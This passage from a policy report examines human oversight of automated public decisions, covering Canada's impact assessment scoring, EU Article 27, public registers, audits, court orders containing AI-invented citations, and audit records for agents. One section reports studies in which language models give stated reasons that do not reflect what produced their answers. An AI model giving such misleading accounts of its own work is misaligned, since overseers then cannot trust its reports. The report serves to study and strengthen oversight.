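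A benefits office can review a random sample of suspensions that nobody appealed and contact the claimants. It should ask whether they received the letter, whether they understood it and why they did not appeal. The office can also use the sample to estimate how many people had a valid case but did not appeal, which its appeal statistics cannot show.

A successful appeal can also help people who never objected. Once the office knows that it counted the claimant's March wages as April income, it can search its logs for other claims where the gap matches a payment made in the first days of the month. If it corrects only this claimant's file, it will keep suspending other people whose employers pay them late, much as Robodebt's letters continued after some recipients had won at the tribunal.

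## Assessments before use, public registers and independent audits

The benefits office discovered that it had misread late wages only when the claimant appealed, and by then she had gone seven weeks without her benefit. An impact assessment is meant to find such faults before a system is used, by documenting whom the system may harm and which safeguards it needs. Public registers let outsiders see which systems exist, and auditors test how the systems and their reviewers perform. Like human review, these safeguards can be formally in place but do little in practice.

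### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal directive on automated decisions took effect in April 2019 and requires departments to assess a system before they use it. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a token reviewer.

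The department fills in an online questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and the 41 about mitigation up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

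If the benefits office were a Canadian department, its risk score might look like this. The example uses the real maximums with invented points for the office.

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits office | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 | Many claimants are poor or disabled |
| System | 17 | 9 | An outside company built the model |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 | Staff cannot explain some of the weights |
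| Decision | 8 | 2 | The decision concerns benefit payments |
| Impact | 52 | 32 | A suspension can lead to debt or eviction |
| Data | 55 | 30 | The model combines personal data from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 96 | 57%, so Level III |

The level determines what the office must do. The table gives the main requirements in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, so details may have changed.

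| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person takes the final decision | A person takes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, if the decision refuses a benefit | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
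| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

At Level III, a caseworker would have to make the final decision on every suspension. But if the office earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points, its score would fall from 96 to 81.6, or 48%, which is Level II. The office could then let the model suspend payments without a caseworker's approval. With 61 points, it would get no deduction, and caseworkers would still have to make the final decisions.

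This makes some sense, because a well-managed project should do less harm. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, audit trails, privacy and recourse, among other things. But an office can do well on most of them even if nobody checks the claimant's payslips before her payments stop. The proposals in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have reduced this problem slightly. At Levels I and II, people would have taken part in quality assurance and been able to override the system. Departments would also have had to record overrides and complaints, and use them to correct faults.

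The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department should get no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it gives a department a lower risk score for not knowing the answer. If the benefits office had never found out how long suspensions last or how they affect disabled claimants, and those answers were worth 12 points, its score would fall to 84, just under 50%, and it would reach Level II without any mitigation.

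Peer reviewers might notice that a department has scored its system at the wrong impact level. The Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* has them check whether the documents support the department's answers in its impact assessment, and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. However, only projects at Levels II to IV need peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A department that wrongly scores its system at Level I therefore doesn't need the review that could have corrected the score.

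In one Level I system, Canada's employment department uses machine learning to find Employment Insurance cases in which recalculating the benefit would change nothing, as Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, gives the system 30 risk points and lists no requirement for peer review or for notice to claimants. Officers recalculate the benefit if a client asks about her file, but a claimant whose case the model wrongly sets aside may have no reason to ask.

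### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private companies that provide public services, and from users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Before first using its model, the benefits office would have to describe:

- the procedure in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
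- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

Article 27 has no scores or levels. The office could write that caseworkers have one minute per file, and its description would be complete even though the oversight is poor. It must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but does not need its approval. The public sees only a summary in an EU database, whereas Canadian departments must publish their final results before a system goes live.

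The European duty does not depend on a points total, so an office can't remove its high-risk model from Article 27 by answering other questions well. The separate duty to assign competent overseers applies whatever the assessment concludes. The Canadian method specifies consequences more precisely but is easier to manipulate.

The office may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the software company. This could save small municipalities a lot of work. In a report on pilots of its own rights assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended better coordination between bodies that use the same algorithm and advised examining how to align the Dutch method with Article 27. But a shared assessment can cover only what the offices have in common. For example, the company may know how its model treats irregular wages but may not know that one office gives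 its caseworkers forty files a morning.

The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for these assessments. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the key elements for a model template. The wording of the questions will matter a great deal. An office could answer "Who oversees the system?" with just a job title, but it would have to run tests to answer "What share of wrong recommendations did your reviewers correct in tests?"

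Article 27 is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so the starting dates given earlier apply to it too.

### How many offices complete an assessment

By April 2024, five years after Canada's directive took effect, departments had published only 18 assessments, according to The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be available on the government's open-data portal "and some are". Neither source provides a compliance rate, because nobody had published a list of the systems that needed an assessment.

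Canada's later register of AI systems does not provide that list either. It has 409 entries, about 160 of them in full use, but many are internal tools for tasks such as translation or search, which probably fall outside the directive. Stakeholders who commented on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* asked for open data on compliance. Such data would let a journalist see which departments had skipped the assessment.

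Auditors in other countries have been able to count missing assessments. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government, reported that 70 organisations had told it about 433 AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. Australia's national audit office found in February 2025 that the tax office had not completed the required data-ethics assessment for 74% of its AI models in production.

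A completed assessment can also come too late to matter. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on older kinds of assessment, such as those for new regulations, found that officials often do only the minimum. Several studies found that officials started assessments late, when there was little room left to consider alternatives. The benefits office would be doing the same if it assessed the model after signing a five-year contract for it. The assessment could still change the letter or the training course, but the office would be unlikely to decide that a points table would have been enough.

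### What registers disclose

A public register lists the automated systems that public bodies use. The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for such entries. In 2024, the government required central departments to use it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Its detailed part covers the tool's role, data and risks, the human decisions that follow, the training reviewers need and the ways to appeal.

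| Register | Number of entries | Information on human review | Police and migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 33 in January 2025 | Yes | The duty does not cover police forces; departments may withhold sensitive details |
| Netherlands | Several hundred in late 2024 | Yes | Bodies may leave out sensitive investigative systems |
| Canada | 409 in November 2025 | No separate field | Includes border and security systems, some in little detail |
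| EU database | Too early for a useful count | In the summary of the rights assessment | In a section closed to the public |

The British figure comes from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which criticised the slow progress, and departments have published more entries since. The number of entries is a poor measure of coverage. The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, also includes entries from municipalities and simple rule-based systems, but it listed only 5%, or about 22, of the 433 AI systems that the Court of Audit counted in central government.

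Canada's register went online in November 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) explains that the register draws on data the government already held. Das and colleagues analysed all the entries, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 24% don't specify what data the system uses. Each entry has fields for the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and results, but the register rarely explains how staff learn to interpret the output or notice failures.

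An entry for software that verifies identity documents, for instance, describes it as working "when certain criteria are met". It does not discuss poor image quality or new kinds of fraud, problems that would leave an officer to sort out the difficult cases. The paper concludes that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability". The researchers studied the entries and did not visit the offices, so the missing descriptions do not prove that staff were untrained. But an outsider can't tell from the register whether staff were trained.

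Adding more fields to registers would help only up to a point. The Dutch entry for Avola, discussed earlier, described human involvement and assured readers that the caseworker has the final say. An entry for the benefits model would be far more useful if it gave the threshold, the number of suspensions a year, the override rate and the results of the latest test of reviewers. Campaigners could then check any similar assurance against the figures.

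Providers of high-risk AI systems and public bodies that use them will each have to submit an entry to the EU database. Public bodies must include summaries of their fundamental-rights and data-protection assessments. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. There is a reasonable case for hiding operational details that a smuggler could use, but the exemption covers whole entries, including the system's existence. The people affected by these systems are also among those least able to challenge a decision. In the UK, the Home Office tool IPIC became public only after about a year of information requests.

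The starting date for registration is unclear, much as it is for Article 86, because the registration article is also outside the postponed sections. An office could argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

### An audit of the benefits office

The office decides what to write in its register entry, so an auditor has to check whether the entry is true. She first has to decide the audit's scope. If she checks only whether the model works as its supplier specified, she may find no fault, because it was built to flag gaps between income records. She should instead ask whether the office suspended benefits for people who were entitled to them, and whether its procedure would have caught the mistake. To answer these questions, she has to examine the threshold, the letters and what the caseworkers did, as well as claims that scored below 50.

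The auditor needs access to the model, its weights and earlier versions, the logs, the case files and the staff. The office using the system should secure this access in its contract with the supplier. Canada's directive requires departments that use proprietary software to retain the right to access and test it for an audit, and to authorise outsiders to do the same. If the supplier prepares the test data, the auditor sees only how the system performs on cases the supplier chose.

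Next she draws 100 suspensions at random from the payment system, because a sample from the log would miss any decision that nobody logged. For each one, she tries to establish from the audit trail what the model received, what the caseworker saw and why he decided as he did. If she fails in 12 cases, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 7% to 20%, so the office probably cannot account for between 700 and 2,000 of its 10,000 suspensions a year. Even if she succeeded in all 100, up to about 3% of the 10,000 could still be impossible to reconstruct. She would need about 300 successes without a failure to bring that limit down to 1%.

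To test the model, she first runs the stored inputs through the stored version and checks that the scores match. She also needs a random sample of claims whose correct outcome someone has established independently, whether or not the model flagged them. Suppose the sample contains these valid claims:

| Claimants | Valid claims | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pay | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
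| Irregular pay | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Total | 5,000 | 70 | 1.4% |

The model wrongly flags only 1.4% of people overall, but it wrongly flags people with irregular pay three times as often. To find out why, the auditor can change one fact at a time. If she moves a payment from 3 April to 31 March and the score falls from 63 to 25, she has found the problem with late wages without waiting for an appeal.

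Auditors need to test what reviewers do as well as read their job descriptions. The ICO's audit toolkit for AI, part of a set it published in 2024, covers human review as a separate area. Under the toolkit, organisations should show that reviewers have the training, time and authority to challenge an output, and that they monitor how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. It also suggests a form of mystery shopping, which means using the seeded cases described earlier. An auditor can use these cases to compare the office's policy with what its caseworkers do when they are busy.

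Neither the toolkit nor the EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention sets a pass mark. Under the checklist, oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe procedures where people's rights are in greater danger. The auditor therefore has to choose a standard and defend it. For the benefits office, she could use the break-even catch rate from the earlier inequality and give wrongful suspensions extra weight.

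The auditor's recommendations should be specific enough for someone to act on. "Show the payment date beside each income figure by 1 March" is easier to carry out and check than "Strengthen human oversight", which could lead to just another training video. She should also recommend that the office search for other claimants with late wages and repay them. Six months later, she should draw a new sample and repeat the tests, since a manager's assurance that the screen has changed does not show that caseworkers now read the date.

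### What national audit offices have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* in May 2022. The court chose algorithms that affect citizens or businesses, from simple rules to more complex models, and assessed them against a framework it had developed the year before. The framework covers governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights. Ethical questions are part of all four areas.

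Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crimes were likely. Simple algorithms were not automatically safe, which fits what happened with Robodebt's division by 26.

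The result is worrying, but it does not measure how often the systems make wrong decisions. A system can fail a requirement on access rights and still make correct decisions, and reviewers can miss most of the mistakes of a system that meets every requirement. The audit also covered a selection of nine algorithms, so it does not establish that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms are deficient.

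In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in September 2023 that seven law-enforcement agencies had started using facial recognition services without requiring staff to be trained. Six of them ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. During that time, the agencies could not have guaranteed that a trained officer checked each match.

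The United Kingdom's National Audit Office reported in 2023 that the Department for Work and Pensions had only a limited ability to test one of its fraud models for unfair effects. The model flags requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In 2024, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis that found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race or sex. The department nevertheless saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because a person always makes the final decision.

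If the model sends too many disabled claimants for review, the reviewers can clear them, but only after a delay, and they will also miss some of the wrong flags. The department would have to measure both the delays and the missed errors before it could treat the human decision as a remedy for the disparity.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud and picked people with high scores for investigation. In 2021 the city's court of audit warned that the model could produce biased results, for instance because its data on language skills could stand in for a migrant background. The city stopped using the model that year.

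The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* later obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in March 2023. The model used 315 characteristics. The reporters could change one characteristic of an imaginary person, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. Being young, female or a parent, or speaking poor Dutch, could raise the score.

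They also found that, for some of the caseworkers' written comments, the software recorded only whether a comment existed, so a favourable remark could count the same as an unfavourable one. Nobody reading the score could tell that the comment's meaning had been lost.

The auditors and the reporters needed different kinds of access. The auditors could identify a risk of bias from the city's documents and its choice of data while the model was still in use. The reporters had the model, so they could show how much a characteristic affected its output. Neither method establishes whether a particular recipient deserved an investigation. That would require her file and the investigator's notes.

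Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer investigation. The city used only 15 characteristics, left out nationality and gender, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on the project in June 2025 with the city's cooperation.

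Tests on past investigations showed that the first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some past cases more weight, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved an investigation. The city ended the project that November.

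Smart Check had a fair amount of what this report recommends, including a readable model and a serious assessment before use, but it still failed its live test. The correction had fitted past investigations, but new applicants differed from the people in them. With only 1,600 applications, some of the differences between groups may also have been due to chance. The pilot was worthwhile because the city was willing to accept a bad result and its caseworkers could continue working without the model. An office that had already dismissed its experienced staff would find it much harder to stop using a model.

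### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A supplier may offer a certificate instead of access. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its AI systems on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body checks that the management system exists and operates, and returns for regular surveillance audits.

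The certificate is reasonable evidence that the software company has someone in charge of AI risks and a process for dealing with complaints. It does not certify the benefits model. The certification body may have looked at only a sample of the company's projects, and it has no duty to calculate how often this model is wrong for people with irregular pay. The certificate's stated scope may cover only one office or product line and leave out the team that built the model.

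Even a certificate that clearly covered the model's developers would not cover the caseworkers, who work for the benefits office. If the office obtained its own certificate, the auditor could start from the office's risk register and internal reports, but she would still have to reconstruct decisions and test reviewers. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

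### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tools.

The central calculation is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is 0.67. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes 0.67 has complied with it and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability,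 and it does not assess whether the candidates were well suited to the job.

Employers can also avoid the audit entirely. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or can override a conclusion that people reached from other evidence. An employer whose recruiters formally weigh the score against other factors can therefore decide that the law does not apply, even if their review is only a token one.

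Researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society checked the websites of 391 employers for a study published in January 2024 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer might have no such tool or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. They called this situation "null compliance".

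In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

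Rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain, because they can't see whether software ranked them or how it treated other people. An enforcement system that relies on complaints will therefore receive very few, just as the benefits office with the vaguest letters would receive the fewest appeals. The comptroller recommended that the department look for violations more actively and use people with the technical knowledge to recognise them.

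## Systems that write text or take actions

An auditor can easily test the benefits model by rerunning a stored claim and checking that it still scores 63. There is no equivalent test for a generative model that summarises files, because two summaries of the same file may differ and the auditor has no threshold for deciding whether the difference matters.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the claimant's file has 60 pages, including the 3 April payslip for work she did in March. The caseworker sees this summary: "The claimant declared €1,150 for April. The tax authority recorded €1,480. She recently moved house. She has not explained the difference."

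All four sentences are true, and the caseworker could check them against the file in a few minutes, but nothing in the summary would lead him to the payslip. The radiologists described earlier had a similar difficulty with cancers that the software failed to mark.

If he needs 20 minutes to read the file and one minute to read the summary, a full check takes 21 minutes, which is longer than working without the tool. If he trusts the summary, he saves 19 minutes by not reading the file, including the page with the payslip.

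### The argument from policing

In their July preprint, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use this problem to argue generally against relying on human review of general-purpose AI. They mean models that will attempt any task someone can describe in words, including those that suppliers sell as specialised products.

Relins and Birks start with older tools, such as software that scores a person's risk of reoffending. The tool does one task with a known error rate, and the officer adds context that it lacks without having to check its workings. A model that summarises intelligence, however, does the analysis the officer would otherwise have done. To find a mistake, he must either already know the right analysis, in which case he did not need the model, or work it out, which repeats the job the force wanted to automate. They conclude that a police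 force can have the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

They also doubt that a force can avoid the problem by keeping such tools for low-stakes work. An incident summary may look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child needs protection. They recommend pausing operational use in policing until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks. They also recommend an independent regulator that could approve uses, require new tests when a model changes, and suspend approval. They would prefer a specialised tool where one would do the job.

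The paper has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiment with officers. Its view of older tools is also too favorable, since police in Detroit and clerks in Poland often failed to correct those as well. Relins and Birks cite experiments with nearly 77,000 people to show how persuasive generated text can be. In those experiments, methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But the experiments concerned political persuasion, so they are weak evidence of how an officer would read a witness summary.

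### When checking costs less than writing

The argument holds only if checking takes about as much work as doing the task. This is roughly true of summaries. But a caseworker might need half an hour to find the rule on late wages in a 300-page manual, and only a minute to confirm a sentence that the model quotes with its page number. The same applies to sums, dates and whether a court case exists. For such tasks, an office can check the model's output properly and still keep most of the time saved.

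However, the check can confirm that a quotation is exact and still miss an exception in the next paragraph of the manual. The office could therefore use the model to find passages but require caseworkers to open certain documents themselves in every case. If those documents had included payslips, the caseworker could have found the late wages in two or three minutes without reading the other pages.

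The office should also have someone read a random sample of files in full and count the summaries that left out a fact that could have changed the decision. If 15 of 500 did, the rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1.8% to 4.9%. Managers could use this estimate to help decide whether to keep the tool.

Even a quick check helps only if people do it. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples of court documents with AI errors from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The collection relies on volunteers and gives no error rate, but many of the errors were invented cases that a lawyer could have looked up.

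National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After he filed further false citations, the court entered judgment against his client. Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) describes a dispute over legal fees in Aberdeen, Mississippi, in which lawyers on both sides, including the city's, filed invented citations. Two of the four lawyers had signed without reading, and the judge wrote of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

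### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a case brought by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to him that the opinion misstated the outcomes or holdings of three earlier cases, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that the opinion also contained invented quotations and that investors suing another company had already cited it in their case. Neals withdrew the opinion and later explained that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission (Neals, 2025).

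On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. According to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025), the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record. Wingate replaced the order three days later and called the mistakes "clerical". He acknowledged the use of AI only after Grassley's inquiry (Route Fifty, *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order*, 2025). Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public court documents.

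Both judges normally required several levels of review, including a citation check, and both said that an early draft had reached the public docket without that review. The cases therefore don't show whether reviewers would have caught the errors, but they do suggest that the filing system should reject any order without a recorded approval. In both cases, the defendants' lawyers noticed the mistakes because they knew who the parties were and had reason to look up the law. A benefits claimant without a lawyer would recognise a wrong wage figure but probably not an invented rule.

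Wingate corrected the order and later issued a longer-lasting injunction. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled that injunction and gave the case to another judge because an observer might doubt the proceedings' impartiality, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* (Overley, 2026) reports that the appeals court referred to "falsehoods and fabrications". Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that his order cited two cases that do not exist.

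In an immigration case from July 2026, a man held by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked a federal court in Michigan to let him post the $35,000 bond that an immigration judge had granted. Government lawyers cited a decision, *Taylor v. Hott*, to argue that the court could not review bond decisions. Judge Hala Jarbou found a commercial arbitration case at the page they gave and no trace of *Taylor v. Hott*, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination* (2026). She thought AI had probably produced the citation, but the government had not admitted this, and she imposed no penalty. The bond had meanwhile come back into effect, so the citation did not decide whether the man could go free.

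### How courts and governments responded

Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Wingate's rule is more promising because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, while an intern had already broken Neals's spoken ban. But printing the cited cases won't reveal an important case that the draft leaves out.

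The federal courts had circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025, shortly after the two orders. It advises judges not to delegate decisions or other core judicial functions to AI, to verify all AI output, and to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. These are recommendations, according to a letter to the senator (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). The public knows the guidance mainly from that letter because the courts declined to share the document, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*.

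Each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy on AI (Law360, *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 502 federal judges and received 112 replies. Of the judges who replied, nearly a quarter said they had no official policy for their staff, and 61.1% had not been offered training or did not know whether it was available (Thomsen, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*). With so few replies, the true figures could be quite different. A judicial task force had prepared 30 recommendations by September 2026, according to *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. But by November, the judiciary's attempts to write formal rules were stalling, partly over how to define AI (Overley, *Judiciary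 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026).

A policy approved in July 2025 lets California's courts either allow or ban generative AI, according to Clough (2025) in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges*. The state's optional model policy covers everything court staff do with such tools, but covers judges only for tasks other than deciding cases (California Courts, 2025). For example, it would apply to a clerk but not a judge who drafts an order with a chatbot.

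*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on how to test and oversee AI. A guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times. A UK testing framework gives an example in which a system passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If the benefits office applied that mark to 10,000 summaries, almost 2,000 could be unacceptable and the system would still pass. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set suitable measures and thresholds before testing, but largely lets them decide which ones. The documents do not consistently require organisations to report how often answers change or how they select outputs for human review.

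### Which outputs reach a reviewer

Yorke's experiment shows why that selection matters. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, assigned one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of the British parliament had asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. The study used eight configurations of the model, which differed in ways such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first.

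Each of the eight configurations matched the human label for between 68.2% and 70.3% of questions, yet 24.3% of questions received different labels from different configurations. For example, five configurations filed a question about help for a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, and three filed it under social welfare. For 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label but the human coders gave another. Running one configuration five times without changes produced differing labels for 5.4% of questions.

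UK guidance suggests sending uncertain outputs to a person. Yorke simulated this by flagging every label with a probability score, extracted from the model, below 0.99. The last row of the table is calculated from the study's figures and counts every label that differs from the human label as an error.

| | Label only | Step-by-step reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the human coders | 69.6% | 68.5% |
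| Labels flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Matches among labels not flagged | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Share of errors that a reviewer would see | about two-thirds | under 3% |

Even a perfect reviewer could therefore correct about two-thirds of the errors under one configuration and almost none under the other. In both cases, a public body could truthfully say that a person checks every uncertain output.

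With step-by-step reasoning, the software may have taken the score from a point before the model reached its answer, so the low share may reflect a poor way of measuring confidence. No reviewers took part, so the study doesn't measure how many flagged errors people would have corrected. It covers one model and one task, sorting short questions into topics, which doesn't test whether a summary leaves out a payslip. Some of the human labels are also debatable. Even so, an office that buys such a tool would need to find out whether its own selection rule has the same fault.

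### What to record

Yorke also lost the raw outputs of the original experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them, which left usable labels and scores for only eight of 17 configurations. The five repeat runs, about five months later, used a general model name instead of a dated version. A supplier can change the model behind such a name, so some of the differences between configurations may have been changes over time. A benefits office with the same gaps in its records could not reconstruct a decision for an appeal.

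The audit trail for a score needs these additions when a system writes text or acts:

| Record | Entry for the late-wages claim | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, including the office's standing instructions | "Summarise the income evidence for April" | Whether the request steered the model away from March |
| Documents retrieved | Declaration and tax record, but no payslip | Whether the model overlooked the payslip or never received it |
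| Model version and settings | Dated version, with all settings | Whether a later test uses the same system |
| Draft as generated | The four-sentence summary | What the caseworker saw |
| Human edits | "Recently" changed to "in February" | Which words came from a person |
| Each action and the permission for it | Payment stopped at 10:32; caseworker's approval required and given | Whether the system acted within its authority |

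The retrieved documents are especially important. If the search step missed the payslip, the office should repair the search, because a better summarising model would not help. A saved prompt would also let someone else check later statements, such as Wingate's that his clerk entered no confidential information into Perplexity.

Edits are weaker evidence. A caseworker may leave a correct draft unchanged after careful reading, or polish the wording without opening the file.

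*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026) proposes a record for agents that runs from the source data through retrieval, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect, with a separate entry whenever one agent passes work to another. It defines an agent's authority as the data the agent may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. These terms are the paper's own and not an established standard, but they would help an investigator distinguish an agent that exceeded its permissions from one whose permissions were too broad.

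### Why a model's reasons are not a record

A model can also write out reasons for its output, but these may not describe what produced it, because the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. An office that stores them as the explanation may therefore be keeping an inaccurate record. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A for a new question where it was wrong, and wrote justifications that didn't mention the pattern.

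More recent work, which Relins and Birks summarise, found the problem without such traps. In 2025 Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Fazl Barez and colleagues concluded the same year that stated reasoning does not make a model interpretable. Relins and Birks add that a police officer cannot tell from reading a justification whether it gives the real basis for a risk summary. Suppliers have since released newer models, which may have different rates of this problem, but an office can't assume that the rate is low for its own tool.

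The model's stated reasons are still useful as claims about the case. If the model writes that the payslip of 3 April covers April work, the caseworker can open the payslip and see that this is false. To learn what influenced the model, the office can change one fact at a time, as the auditor did with the payment date. To test the effect of the claimant's change of address, it would need to generate perhaps 20 recommendations with that fact and 20 without it, because the model may give different recommendations even when the facts are the same.

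### Approving each action or limiting permissions

Agents also need a different kind of checkpoint, because they can act between one human decision and the next. Suppose the office's agent takes 12 steps to handle a claim, such as fetching records, comparing figures, writing to the claimant and stopping the payment. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the agent will make at least one error in about 11% of claims.

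| | Approve every action | Limit permissions | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
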